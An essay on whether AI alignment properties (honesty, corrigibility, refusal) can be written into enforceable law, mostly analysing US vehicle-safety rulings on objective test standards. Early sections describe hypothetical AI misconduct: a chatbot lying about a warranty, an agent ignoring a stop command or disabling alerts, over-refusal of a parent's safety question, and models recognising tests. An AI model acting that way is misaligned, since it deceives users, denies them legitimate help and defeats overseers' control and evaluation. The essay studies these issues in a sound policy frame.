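# Can AI alignment properties be stated objectively enough to be enforced in law?

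## Alignment properties and the ways law enforces a requirement

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people want. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a normative problem, how a system ought to act, and a technical problem, how to get the system to act that way. So far, the companies that build the systems have mostly dealt with both. They write a specification of the behaviour they want and train a model against it, with people and other AI models grading its output. If a legislature took over part of the specification, it would have to word that part clearly enough for a company to tell whether it complies and for a court to check. Companies don't have to meet that standard in their own documents.

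### Honesty, corrigibility and refusal

An alignment property, such as honesty, is a trait of a model's behaviour that its makers or the public want it to have. An honest model does not assert what it represents as false, and does not try to create false beliefs. A shop's chatbot lies if it answers a neutral question by explaining that the warranty excludes water damage, then assures a hesitant buyer that the warranty covers everything. If the shop had loaded the wrong warranty terms and the chatbot repeated them to everyone, it would be inaccurate but still honest.

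In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish lying from inaccuracy. A model lies when it states something it does not believe so that the listener will accept it, and it is inaccurate when its belief is false. A test that compares a model's answers only with the truth therefore measures mostly what the model knows, and Ren and colleagues criticize developers for presenting such tests as evidence of honesty. They treat a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided that the answer is consistent with its replies to related questions. Intent is harder to define, and Kolt and colleagues warn that legal concepts built for humans, including intent, do not necessarily suit AI systems.

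Corrigibility means accepting correction, modification and shutdown by authorised people, without resisting or undermining them. Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to book travel for twelve people and, halfway through, tells it to stop. A corrigible agent would stop, rather than rush through the remaining bookings or switch off the alerts that let the manager see them. A law on corrigibility would have to define who is authorised to make corrections. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that aligning a system with its developer can leave its users with less control, since the system may refuse instructions that conflict with its training.

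Refusal behaviour means which requests a model declines and which it answers. Most people would want a model to decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, but to answer a parent who asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Refusing to answer the parent would be over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request. Any requirement has to address both over-refusal and answering harmful requests, because a model that declined everything would avoid giving harmful answers but would be useless.

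Developers and researchers look for these properties with evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's behaviour with set inputs and a scoring rule. In MASK, the benchmark that Ren and colleagues built for honesty, each item combines a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie with neutral questions about the same fact. A second AI model, the grader model, reads the replies and works out what each one asserts, and a program compares the results. *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) describes a test closer to corrigibility, with 900 tasks. Each task specifies a job for an agent, a condition that should limit or interrupt the job, an action the agent should then not complete, and a criterion for judging whether it went ahead anyway. Both designs assume that a model behaves under test as it does in use. This is now doubtful because models regularly identify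 evaluation prompts as tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Three routes of enforcement

One way to enforce a requirement is to set a standard and check products against it before or at the point of sale. For example, the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* prohibits anyone from making a vehicle for sale, selling it or importing it unless it complies with the applicable safety standards and is covered by a certification. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks a sample. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 account of its compliance office, describes how the agency buys new cars from ordinary dealerships and sends them to contract laboratories, which follow a written procedure step by step. If a car fails, its maker may examine the car, the calibration of the instruments and the detailed results,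 and may question the laboratory's staff. If the evidence of noncompliance holds up, the agency presses for a recall, and a maker that refuses can face a public hearing and legal action.

Manufacturers can read the same laboratory procedure and use it on their own cars. NHTSA advises them to test more stringently than the procedure does, to leave a margin, and warns that passing it does not guarantee compliance with the standard. The arrangement works because a manufacturer can expect its own test to give roughly the same result as the government's.

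Liability after harm needs no such test. An injured person sues, and a court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, meaning the care that a prudent person or company would have taken in the circumstances. No rule has to have specified the missing precaution beforehand. Under the U.S. Code, meeting a vehicle safety standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", so a carmaker can pass every federal test and still lose in court. Liability can therefore cover a property that is hard to measure, but only if a victim knows about the harm and can trace it to the defendant. If an agent resisted shutdown but did no damage, nobody would have an injury to sue over.

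The remaining route is an order from a court (an injunction) or an agency that tells a named party to do something or to stop, with penalties for disobedience. Under Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and others who act in concert with them, once they have actual notice of it. ("Agents" here are legal representatives, not AI agents.) The rule does not list AI models, and Kolt and colleagues observe that AI systems do not currently qualify as legal actors that can bear duties, so an order that a model be honest would in practice be an order to the company that makes or runs it. The AI statutes of California, New York and the European Union likewise place duties on developers.

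### Rules and open standards

Whichever route lawmakers pick, they can word the requirement as a rule, such as "this truck must stop within 245 feet," or as an open standard, such as "drive reasonably." These terms can be confusing, because what American law calls a motor vehicle safety standard is usually a rule in this sense.

The usual starting point on the choice is Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis that turns on when the law gets its content. With a rule, somebody works out the content before people act. With an open standard, a court supplies it afterwards. Rules typically cost more to create. Open standards tend to cost more to use, both for the person deciding what to do and for the judge looking back at what that person did. One can put the comparison as a line of arithmetic. Let F be the extra cost of drafting the rule, n the number of occasions on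 which somebody has to apply it, and d the saving on each occasion. The rule is cheaper overall when

n × d > F.

Braking distance suits a rule because the same question comes up for many trucks. When conduct is rare and different each time, most of the effort of drafting a rule would go into situations that never occur. Kaplow adds that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with an open standard whose content is decided only after they have acted.

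Kaplow (2012) stresses in *General Characteristics of Rules* that when a law's content is decided is a separate matter from how detailed it is. A single speed limit for every road is simple and a table of limits by road, weather and vehicle weight is complicated, but lawmakers set both before anyone drives. A proposal to make an AI law "more precise" could mean drawing more distinctions or deciding earlier what the law requires, and these have different costs.

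Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply this kind of reasoning to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Their example of a principle is that such systems "should be safe and secure", and their example of a rule is that developers must evaluate models for dangerous capabilities by following a set protocol. They see a spectrum between the two and recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, under close supervision, and move towards rules over time. Kaplow's arithmetic partly supports that order, because a regulator whose rule goes out of date with each generation of models must incur F each time. But the recommendation depends on assumptions that the paper lists, including that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can live with uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues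 accept that someone who doubts those assumptions might want more rules from the start.

The unclear boundaries of general words also limit how precise a rule can be. The standard illustration is a ban on vehicles in a park, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used in a 1958 debate with Lon Fuller. Schauer (2008) revisits the debate in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications and a surrounding penumbra of doubtful ones. A car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates and a child's electric toy car may or may not be. Fuller answered that the language of a rule, by itself, could never determine any legal outcome. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart called the uncertainty about what general words cover their open texture. He argued that better drafting can reduce it but never remove it, because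 lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want done about an unforeseen case until it arises. The people who banned vehicles, for example, chose quiet over cars but never weighed quiet against the pleasure of children with toy cars.

The wording of an AI law would have the same problem. An agent that ignores a stop command is in the core of "resisting shutdown", but it is less clear whether the term covers an agent that takes four more seconds to finish saving a file so as not to corrupt it. Similarly, a chatbot that lies about a warranty is in the core of "deceiving", while one that bluffs in a game of poker at the player's request is outside it. A drafter can freeze the definition so that it covers all of these cases or none, but Hart objects that this settles later cases "in the dark".

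Hart also described how a legislature may state a vague aim and leave an expert body to turn it into specific rules before anyone faces a penalty. The Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act of 2010, reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code, is an example. Congress wanted electric and hybrid cars to make a sound by which blind people and other pedestrians could "reasonably detect" them, and told the Secretary of Transportation to determine the minimum sound level needed. Where circumstances vary too much for specific rules, the law falls back on due care, and people may learn only afterwards, from a court, what it required of them.

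According to Hart, rules work well by themselves where one feature of a situation nearly always outweighs the rest. His example is killing, which the law can forbid with a short list of exceptions. A rule against helping someone build a weapon of mass murder looks similar, but a rule against creating false impressions would need far more exceptions, to allow for fiction, play and ordinary tact.

### Three legal questions that are easy to confuse

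Critics who call a proposed AI requirement "too vague to enforce" may be making any of three objections, each with a different legal source.

A legal requirement can be defective because it is not objective. Under the U.S. Code, a motor vehicle safety standard has to be practicable and has to serve a need for safer vehicles, and it must also "be stated in objective terms". In *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the judges treated those words as a criterion Congress had set for the agency's work. The statutory conditions can delay even a standard that Congress has ordered. The 2021 law that ordered a standard for technology that detects drunk drivers allows an extension if no standard can meet the conditions in time, and requires regular reports on the reasons.

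Only some statutes require standards to be stated in objective terms. The clause in the vehicle safety statute binds the Secretary of Transportation when the Secretary writes vehicle safety standards. It does not bind a state legislature, or an agency acting under a statute with no such clause. Congress did not apply it to the rest of the vehicle code either. The section that bans the sale of noncomplying cars excuses a person who had no reason to know of the fault "despite exercising reasonable care", which is a very open-ended standard. Congress could copy the objective-terms clause into an AI statute or leave it out.

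Another objection is constitutional. Due process requires fair notice, so people cannot be penalized under a rule they could not have identified in advance. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, courts strike down laws too unclear to guide conduct or to restrain the officials who enforce them. No legislature can opt out of these limits. But the limits require much less precision than an instrument reading, as shown by negligence law's long reliance on "reasonable care".

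The last is about court orders. Rule 65(d) requires every injunction to state its terms specifically and to describe in reasonable detail the acts it restrains or requires, without referring the reader to another document. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recently held that an injunction was not specific enough when it told a university to "preserve" its women's beach volleyball, bowling, golf and other varsity teams during a lawsuit. Most people would say they know what preserving a team means, so an order to "keep the model honest" might also be found too vague. An order to follow the company's own published specification would violate the ban on referring to other documents.

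The same sentence can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A rule that "developers shall use reasonable care to prevent their models from deceiving users" would fail as a vehicle-style safety standard because it contains no test for measuring compliance. As a statute, it would probably survive a vagueness challenge, since courts have long experience with reasonable care. An injunction with the same wording would tell the developer too little about what to do. Whether the law can enforce alignment is therefore several questions. For each property, we need to ask whether a lawmaker can state it in objective terms, clearly enough to satisfy the Constitution, or precisely enough for a court to order. The answers may differ for honesty, corrigibility and proper refusal.

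## What "objective" meant in Chrysler v. Department of Transportation

The vehicle safety statute requires standards to be "stated in objective terms" but does not define the phrase. NHTSA works from a definition in a December 1972 ruling by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Chrysler, Jeep, American Motors, Ford and an association of car importers had asked the court to review a standard that in effect required airbags. Their main success was the court's holding that the agency had not described the crash test dummy precisely enough. John Peck wrote the majority opinion in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). William Miller, another of the three judges, agreed with much of it but dissented over the dummy.

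### A standard measured on a dummy

Standard 208 began in 1967 as a requirement to install seat belts. Few people used them; according to figures in the record, lap belt use was 20 to 30%, and use of lap and shoulder belts together was 1 to 5%. NHTSA therefore turned to passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. In an airbag, a sensor detects the sudden deceleration of a crash, gas fills a bag in front of the occupant, and the bag deflates, all in less than half a second. The revised standard was a performance standard, meaning that it set the required result and left the design to the manufacturer, so it did not explicitly require airbags. But the manufacturers argued that only an airbag could achieve the result, and Peck found nothing in the record to contradict them.

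By August 15, 1975, every new car had to protect all its occupants passively in a head-on crash into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour, an angled crash into a barrier, a 20-mile-per-hour side impact and a rollover. Instruments inside dummies would measure the protection. The dummy's chest could not decelerate at more than 60 g (sixty times the acceleration of gravity), except for very short peaks. The load on its upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds. For the head, a formula combined the strength and duration of the deceleration into a "severity index", which could not exceed 1,000.

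NHTSA wanted the court to check little more than whether the agency had followed the right procedure in issuing the standard. Peck called that "virtually no review at all". Congress had limited what the agency could issue, so the court had to examine the technical record to see whether the standard stayed within those limits. Without that review, the words "objective" and "practicable" would have been advice to the agency, and manufacturers could not have used them in court.

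The manufacturers then attacked the standard under each of the statute's three conditions. They said it was not practicable because the law let NHTSA require only devices that had already been developed. Peck answered that a House committee had told the agency to consider whether manufacturers had the technological ability to meet a goal, which would be pointless if the agency could require only existing technology. A standard could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business, but it could make manufacturers spend more on safety research. The manufacturers also said that airbags did not meet the need for safety because belts worked better. The court found that belts did better in rollovers and multiple impacts, while airbags spread the force over more of the body and did not depend on people remembering or choosing to buckle up. It left that choice to the agency, but ruled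 for the manufacturers on the third condition, objectivity.

### The three-part definition

The 1966 Act required safety standards to be stated in objective terms and defined a safety standard as one that "provides objective criteria". The House committee explained that people should be able to determine by measurement whether a car complies, "without recourse to any subjective determination".

Peck took the reason for this from the manufacturers' duty to check their own cars. At the time, they faced penalties of up to $1,000 for each car that did not comply, to a maximum of $400,000, and a court could stop them from selling the cars, so they had to be able to rely on their own tests. (Later disputes, in *Paccar v. NHTSA*, and a 1998 case against Chrysler, concerned tests that manufacturers could not reproduce or had not been told about.)

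Under the opinion's definition, an objective test must be able to produce "identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated". It must demonstrate compliance decisively through a rational test procedure, and its outcome must depend on instrument readings rather than "the subjective opinions of human beings". Peck never explains what makes a procedure rational, and the question didn't affect the outcome of the case. The arguments were about repeatability and human judgment.

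The definition came from the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, which had written it in comments to NHTSA when the agency first proposed the dummy. The Center thought the dummy was too loosely specified. By the time of the lawsuit, the Center was defending the standard, and it warned the court that striking the standard down over the test would let "the tail wag the dog". Peck adopted the Center's definition but rejected its warning, writing that the dog was the injury limits and the test procedures together, and the tail was the manufacturer's hardware, which each company could design as it liked.

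The requirement about instruments still allows a person to take the reading by eye. In the rollover test, every part of the dummy had to stay inside the car, and somebody would check this by looking. Miller complained that such a test would fail the majority's definition. Peck replied in a footnote that simple visual observation is objective as long as "there is no room for disagreement concerning the results". The definition therefore excludes results on which two competent observers could reasonably differ.

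### What was wrong with the dummy

Standard 208 required a dummy built to Recommended Practice J963, a document of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). J963 described a figure with the basic size, shape, mass and movement of a human body. Peck found that it left at least three parts too open:

- **The neck.** J963 did not adequately limit its flexibility, so a builder could make it very stiff, very flexible or something in between. The choice significantly changed the forces on the head.
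- **The chest.** A procedure for measuring its springiness allowed enough variation that two dummies could both satisfy J963 and still record very different peak decelerations.
- **The head.** J963 asked for a structure "geometrically similar to the human head" with a pliable covering, but gave no thickness for the covering and did not say how it should respond to an impact.

Suppose the limit is 60 g. A manufacturer crashes a car, and the dummy's chest records 55 g. NHTSA crashes an identical car in the same way, but its dummy has a stiffer chest and records 65 g. The car passes the manufacturer's test and fails NHTSA's, although both dummies meet the specification and every sensor works perfectly. The test was therefore not objective, even though it used instruments and a numerical limit. The Center for Auto Safety had made the same point in its comments, saying that anyone who wanted a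 J963 dummy would have to hire an engineer to finish designing it.

J963's drafters had not intended it for this use. According to the minutes of a May 1971 SAE subcommittee meeting, the document "was intended to specify a research tool", so its drafters had written it in general terms, and it could serve only as a guide until somebody published fuller specifications. A government laboratory and the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory also concluded that the dummy needed a more complete description, and General Motors sent NHTSA suggested changes. NHTSA had only called J963 the best or most complete specification available, and in October 1971 it conceded that J963 did not completely define all the characteristics that might affect a crash test.

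NHTSA gave the court two reasons to uphold the standard anyway. One was that better specifications were coming. Peck dismissed this because a company cannot develop a restraint to meet a limit if it cannot reliably tell whether the restraint meets it.

The other was a promise of leniency. If a car passed the manufacturer's test but failed the government's, NHTSA would investigate. It would not treat the failure as noncompliance if it concluded that the manufacturer had tested properly, with dummies that met the specification, and that the dummies had caused the difference in results. Peck called this promise "illusory" because it left as many as three subjective judgments to the agency. The opinion specifies only one, which is what caused the difference. The others are presumably whether the manufacturer ran its tests properly and whether those tests showed compliance. A manufacturer would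 still depend on the agency's opinion of its engineering, though the House committee had wanted measurement to replace such opinions.

The court's central holding was that Congress let NHTSA compel manufacturers to invent a safety device that did not yet exist, but did not let it make them also invent the test for judging that device. The court invalidated the paragraph that required the J963 dummy and kept the parts of the standard that did not depend on it. It told the agency to write any new dummy specification in objective terms that would "assure comparable results among testing agencies", and to delay the passive restraint deadline until a reasonable time after that. The court also sent back the standard's treatment of convertibles and sports cars, on a separate ground. The Act required the agency to consider whether a standard suited each type of vehicle, and a soft-top convertible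 could not pass the rollover test.

### Judge Miller's disagreement

Miller accepted that NHTSA could force the industry to develop airbags. The dissent begins with the text of the Act, one section of which allows the Secretary to help others develop both safety standards and "methods for inspecting and testing" whether vehicles comply with them. Congress evidently distinguished between the two, and it mentioned only the standards when it imposed the duty to be objective. Miller concluded that the duty did not extend to the test device.

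The House committee had written of "objective measurement" and the Senate committee of the "measurable performance" of a braking system, so Miller read "objective" as "measurable", in contrast to "qualitative". Standard 208's limits for the chest, head and leg were all numbers that an instrument could measure. On this reading, the standard was objective on the day NHTSA issued it, and the condition of the dummy was a separate issue. Measurement could also include inspection by eye, as in the rollover test.

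If both premises hold, the agency had to give manufacturers a complete description of the dummy only within a reasonable time before the standard took effect. Until then, it could make the industry help develop the dummy. Miller supported this with legislative history. The industry had asked Congress to say that both safety devices and test methods should use technology that was available or soon could be, but Congress did not adopt the language. The majority had cited that refusal as evidence that the agency could make manufacturers invent devices, and Miller thought the refusal must also apply to tests.

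The dissent also exposes an inconsistency in the majority opinion. The Act called for performance standards, and the legislative history said the agency should stay out of questions of design. Yet the majority agreed with NHTSA that the agency could specify the dummy's design with blueprints, since the dummy was "merely a test instrument". Miller pointed out that this treats the dummy as separate from the standard for one purpose and as part of it for another, and the majority does not really answer him.

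Miller's interpretation also has a problem. A 60 g reading always comes from a particular dummy's chest. If nobody has specified how stiff that chest must be, the limit is measurable but does not determine how much protection a car must give. A manufacturer could design to the limit in good faith and still not know whether it had done enough. The majority seems right on this point, at least for a test in which the instrument's construction affects the result as much as the dummy's did.

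The two sides were closer than their language suggests, since Miller also thought that manufacturers must have the full test before they had to comply. They disagreed about who had to develop it and whether NHTSA could set a binding standard in the meantime. Miller feared that the majority's answer would let an industry avoid a new safety technology just because nobody had yet developed a way to test it. He thought that testing methods improve only when a new technology creates the need for them, so waiting for the test "puts the cart before the horse". He also described objectivity as a matter of degree, so that a test could be somewhat less objective than the standard it served and still produce valid results.

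### After the ruling

The same three judges soon had to decide how much of Standard 208 was still valid without the dummy. For cars built between August 1973 and August 1975, NHTSA had allowed manufacturers to comply without airbags by installing seat belts with an ignition interlock, which keeps the engine from starting until the people in front have buckled up. The belts for the driver and the right front passenger had to meet the injury limits, as measured on the J963 dummy. Everyone agreed that this requirement could not remain in force. Ford argued that the belts now had no test and that the whole interlock rule should go back to the agency.

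In *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, Peck (1973) found a test in an existing rule. Standard 209 already set detailed manufacturing requirements for seat belts, including the webbing's breaking strength, colourfastness and resistance to micro-organisms. The front belts would have to meet that standard, and the interlock requirement survived. Peck admitted that the arguments were close and that pragmatism had helped decide the case. He also treated the injury limits and the dummy as one, because the limits "are the readings obtained from the instrumented test dummy". This was the majority's position in the first case, and this time Miller did not write separately.

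In August 1973, eight months after the first ruling, NHTSA created a new part of the federal regulations that fixed the dummy's design with blueprints. Two years earlier, it had said that doing this would be legal but did not appear desirable. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 572—Anthropomorphic Test Devices* (2020) describes this dummy in about 250 drawings and specifications, and adds a physical test for each part that the court had faulted. A laboratory drops the head 10 inches onto a steel plate two inches thick, and the peak acceleration must be between 210 g and 260 g. It swings the neck on a pendulum, and the head must rotate by 68 degrees, give or take five. It strikes the chest with a probe at two set speeds, and the chest must not push back or sink in by more than stated amounts. The laboratory must wait at least two hours between head drops.

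These figures also give an idea of what "identical results" means in practice. No two dummies are identical, so the regulation sets a range and accepts any dummy within it. *The Process of Evaluation and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*, by NHTSA staff Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly, describes how the agency arrives at such ranges. It interprets the court's first requirement as repeatability (one dummy responds the same way each time) and reproducibility (different dummies respond alike). For a new lower leg, NHTSA staff bought samples from several manufacturers, ran each test three times on every leg, and set the limits at 90% and 110% of the average response. Laboratories typically run the certification tests on a dummy immediately before and after a crash test to support the result.

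The agency also makes sure that the drawings are freely available, without patent or other proprietary restrictions, before it considers a dummy for the regulations. For a dummy of a ten-year-old child, two companies each designed one half and then exchanged drawings so that each could build the whole. NHTSA bought a complete dummy from each company. It also bought the two original halves and put them together as a third. Rhule and colleagues report that the two companies' dummies weighed 77.15 and 78.08 pounds, against a specification of 77.61 pounds with a tolerance of two pounds. Under J963, by contrast, two manufacturers were unlikely to end up with the same dummy unless they bought from the same supplier.

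The work has also been continuous. In January 2025, more than fifty years after the ruling, NHTSA revised the specification for the chest jacket of a small female dummy used in Standard 208 tests (*Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference*). The jackets in use did not match the written specification, and the agency wanted to keep the variation between manufacturers sufficiently low.

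Miller had predicted that the majority's decision would postpone airbags indefinitely. The Department of Justice's *Geier v. American Honda* brief dates the phase-in of passive restraints to the 1987 model year, twelve years after the original deadline. But the lack of an objective dummy can account for only a small part of the delay, since NHTSA had a new specification within months. Most of the delay was political. Drivers disliked the ignition interlock so much that Congress banned it in 1974 and gave itself the power to veto certain later changes to Standard 208. One Secretary of Transportation then chose a trial with up to 500,000 cars instead of a mandate. The next ordered a mandate, which a federal appeals court upheld in 1979, but NHTSA later rescinded it. The Supreme Court held the rescission arbitrary in 1983, as ELR's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States v. State Farm*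 (1983) summarizes, and the Secretary issued a new version the following year.

### What the court did not decide, and how far the ruling reaches

The manufacturers had also argued that the dummy was a poor predictor of what would happen to a person. The Sixth Circuit did not decide that question, having already found the dummy inadequate because its specification let dummies vary too much. In *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, the appeals court decision that upheld the later mandate, Wright (1979) mistakenly states that the Sixth Circuit had found that the dummies did not replicate several characteristics of the human body.

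A dummy with a solid steel chest might give the same reading in every laboratory without indicating whether a person's ribs would break. It would satisfy the definition of objectivity, so a challenger would probably have to argue that the standard did not meet the need for motor vehicle safety. NHTSA addressed both repeatability and relevance to human injury when it replaced J963. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the dummy specifications are meant to produce repeatable measurements and to reflect adequately how well a vehicle protects human occupants.

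The court also did not decide whether the standard was unconstitutionally vague. The manufacturers had raised the point, but Peck decided the case on the statute and did not need to address it, so the ruling is not authority on what the Constitution requires.

The definition covers only one phrase in one Act, and Congress has worded other safety statutes differently. Peck even limited it to "the context of this case", but Miller objected that a word in a statute must mean the same thing in every case under that statute. Miller was right, and NHTSA has treated the definition as general.

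The closest match is the *Flammable Fabrics Act*, whose standards for how easily cloth may burn must also be "stated in objective terms". Miller's argument that the duty to be objective applies to the standard and not to the test would be much harder to make there, because that Act describes a flammability standard as "including conditions and manner of testing".

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 has a weaker objectivity requirement than the vehicle statute. Section 6(b)(5), which covers toxic materials and other harmful agents, tells the Secretary of Labor to express a standard in terms of objective criteria and of the performance desired, but only "whenever practicable". If an employer complained that such a standard was not objective, the Secretary could reply that an objective one was not practicable. Under the vehicle statute, NHTSA could not defend the J963 dummy by saying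 that nothing better existed.

The Consumer Product Safety Act has no such clause. It allows the Consumer Product Safety Commission to set performance requirements or require warnings and instructions, as long as each is reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury. A manufacturer could still challenge a badly specified test under that Act, for example by arguing that the evidence did not show it would reduce injuries, but could not rely on the Sixth Circuit's definition of "objective", because the Act does not use that word as a requirement.

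## Tests that makers cannot reproduce or were not told about

Even an objective test is of little use to a manufacturer that cannot reproduce it or does not know how the government will run it. Two federal appeals courts dealt with these problems, one in a 1978 case about truck brakes and the other in a 1998 case about seat belts. The same arguments have come up again in a dispute over a standard for software.

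### Truck brakes and skid numbers

Standard 121 limited how far a truck with air brakes could travel while stopping. NHTSA first proposed a limit of 217 feet from 60 miles per hour, then relaxed it several times as manufacturers struggled to meet it in mass production. By 1976 the limit was 293 feet. The challengers in the Ninth Circuit's *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978) included Paccar, which built Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, and an association of companies that turn bare chassis into dump trucks, cement trucks and garbage trucks.

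Stopping distance depends on the road as well as the brakes, so NHTSA specified a skid number, a measure of the friction between tire and pavement, of 75 for the dry road and 30 for the wet one. The manufacturers objected that a surface's skid number changes over time and with use, which they said made the test neither objective nor practicable.

Judge Ely, writing for the court, held that the test was objective. The Sixth Circuit had required a test to give identical results when its conditions are exactly duplicated. The same truck will stop in the same distance on two tracks with the same friction, so the result depends on measurement rather than opinion. A friction number of 75 is definite even if a road with that friction is hard to build and maintain. Laboratories using the J963 dummy, by contrast, had nothing definite to duplicate.

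The record makes this distinction less clear than the opinion suggests. The formula for the skid number assumed a particular tire that was no longer made, and the available tires gave different results. A skid number of 75 starts to look undefined if nobody can buy the tire that defines it. Ely agreed that the numbers were "ill-chosen" but did not treat this as a failure of objectivity.

The court did find that the test was not practicable, because a manufacturer could not run a test of its own that would assure it of passing NHTSA's. Practicability concerns technological ability and cost, and Ely applied it to the test as well as the truck.

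A simplified calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that stopping distance is inversely proportional to the skid number. A truck that stops in 280 feet on a surface of 75 meets the 293-foot limit. On a track that has worn down to 70, the same truck needs

280 × 75/70 = 300 feet,

and fails. A manufacturer that wanted to be safe from such a track would have to build a truck that stops within about 273 feet on a true 75 surface, some 20 feet better than the law requires. Ely said that manufacturers' only recourse was to "overcompensate" by testing on roads much slicker than the regulation specified.

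Overbuilding also created risks. Manufacturers told NHTSA that variation in production and test procedures forced them to leave large margins, and that the powerful brakes this required could make a truck unstable. NHTSA later blamed large margins and variable components for the poor handling of some trucks.

NHTSA replied that it allowed for the problem by testing on a stickier surface, with a skid number of 85. On the same simplified assumption, a truck that stops in 293 feet on that surface would need 332 feet on one with a skid number of 75. The limit NHTSA enforced was therefore much looser than the published one as long as it kept to this practice, and a manufacturer that relied on the practice would find its trucks failing if NHTSA stopped. The court held that such "informal assurances are not enough", and that manufacturers are entitled to criteria "that they can rely upon with certainty".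 It ruled the same way on the time between test runs, how long a wheel could lock and how much the track could curve, none of which NHTSA had specified.

Under the ruling, manufacturers may still have to leave safety margins. A manufacturer has to allow for differences between trucks of the same model because it controls its own production, but it does not control the government's track. Ely did not make this distinction explicitly, but it explains why the court could object to overcompensation even though NHTSA has always expected companies to leave some margin.

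The country had only four suitable test tracks, and testing one truck cost between $2,000 and $4,000, which the companies that finish other firms' chassis could not afford for every vehicle. NHTSA said they needed only to show due care, perhaps by testing a sample or by calculation. But the regulation described no method except the road test, and the court pointed out that NHTSA's future leaders might not accept the alternatives its present leaders suggested. The court told NHTSA to propose a method that the agency would recognize as due care if a company followed it.

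The court invalidated the 60-mile-per-hour stopping distances for a different reason. It wanted NHTSA to have better evidence that the trucks were safe in use before the distances could apply. To stop within those distances without locking its wheels, a truck in practice needed an antilock device, a small computer on each axle that briefly releases the brake when a wheel begins to lock. These devices often failed in service, sometimes because of radio interference. One freight company's spot check of its trailers found that 65% of the devices malfunctioned, and General Motors found 59% not working in its own check. When a device failed, the new, stronger front brakes could make a truck swerve or jackknife. NHTSA admitted that it had done no compliance testing in the year after the standard took effect. A test track with constant friction would not have prevented these failures, since the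 devices typically broke down after the truck had left the factory.

### A seat belt test with a missing instruction

*United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation* (D.C. Circuit, 1998) concerned Standard 210, which requires the points where seat belts attach to a car to withstand a pull that rises to 3,000 pounds over 30 seconds and stays there for another ten. The laboratory pulls on an L-shaped metal block that stands in for a human pelvis. Nobody disputed the measurements, but the standard did not specify where on the seat to put the block.

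Chrysler tested the designs of its 1995 Cirrus and Dodge Stratus with the block against the seat back, and they passed. In July 1995 a laboratory working for NHTSA tested a Cirrus with the block further forward, to keep the buckles and webbing from breaking. One of the rear anchorages gave way after about 24 seconds, at 2,829 pounds. Chrysler repeated the test with the block forward and got similar results, so a manufacturer could reproduce the test once it knew the laboratory's setup. Chrysler argued that it had used a permissible setup and passed, so the result of a different setup did not matter. It refused to recall the roughly 91,000 cars, and the government sued.

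NHTSA conceded that neither the standard nor its own laboratory procedure specified a position for the block. It relied on a 1991 notice announcing a presumption that if a standard does not specify a test condition, the car must pass under every version of it. By the time of the lawsuit, NHTSA held more specifically that the car had to pass with the block anywhere from 2 to 6.5 inches in front of the seat back, which corresponds to the belt lengths of people ranging from an average six-year-old to a very large man. That range comes from Standard 208, the airbag standard, and does not appear in Standard 210.

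Chief Judge Edwards, writing for the court, applied a rule from *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (1995), in which the D.C. Circuit held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not penalize General Electric for breaking regulations when the company had no fair warning of how the agency interpreted them. The test is whether a company acting in good faith could identify, with "ascertainable certainty", what the agency expected. An agency's reading of its own rule can be legally acceptable and still fail this test if a company could not have worked it out beforehand.

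The court found that Chrysler could not have worked out where the block had to go. The 1991 notice did not mention the block and was far too general for a reader to know to consult another standard. NHTSA's own drawing of a typical test showed the block against the seat back, and the agency had tested other cars that way. The procedure also let a laboratory replace seat belt buckles that might break, which suggested that the block could go against the seat back, since that position puts the buckles at risk. Even the laboratory's test of the Cirrus matched Standard 208 on belt length but not on height and angle. Edwards wrote that Chrysler might have satisfied NHTSA with "extraordinary intuition" or the help of a psychic, but that the law did not require either.

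The trial judge had agreed that Chrysler lacked notice and had not violated the Act, but ordered a recall anyway, reasoning that a recall is a remedy, not a punishment. The D.C. Circuit reversed the order. It saw no real difference between violating a standard and failing to comply with one, and a recall costs a company money just as a fine does.

### What an agency can leave open

NHTSA lost because Standard 210 did not give the range of positions at which cars had to pass. Edwards said that the agency could have written the range into that standard or referred there to the range in Standard 208. A regulator can therefore require a product to pass under any condition within stated limits, which also makes it harder for a manufacturer to design for one test. But it cannot leave the condition out of the standard and choose one after the product has failed.

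Fair notice is a constitutional requirement, so it also applies outside the vehicle statute. *General Electric* was about environmental regulations, and a developer could raise the same defense under an AI law. If a regulation required a chatbot to reach a certain honesty score but did not specify the instructions it would receive before the questions, a developer that passed with one set of instructions could use Chrysler's defense after failing with another.

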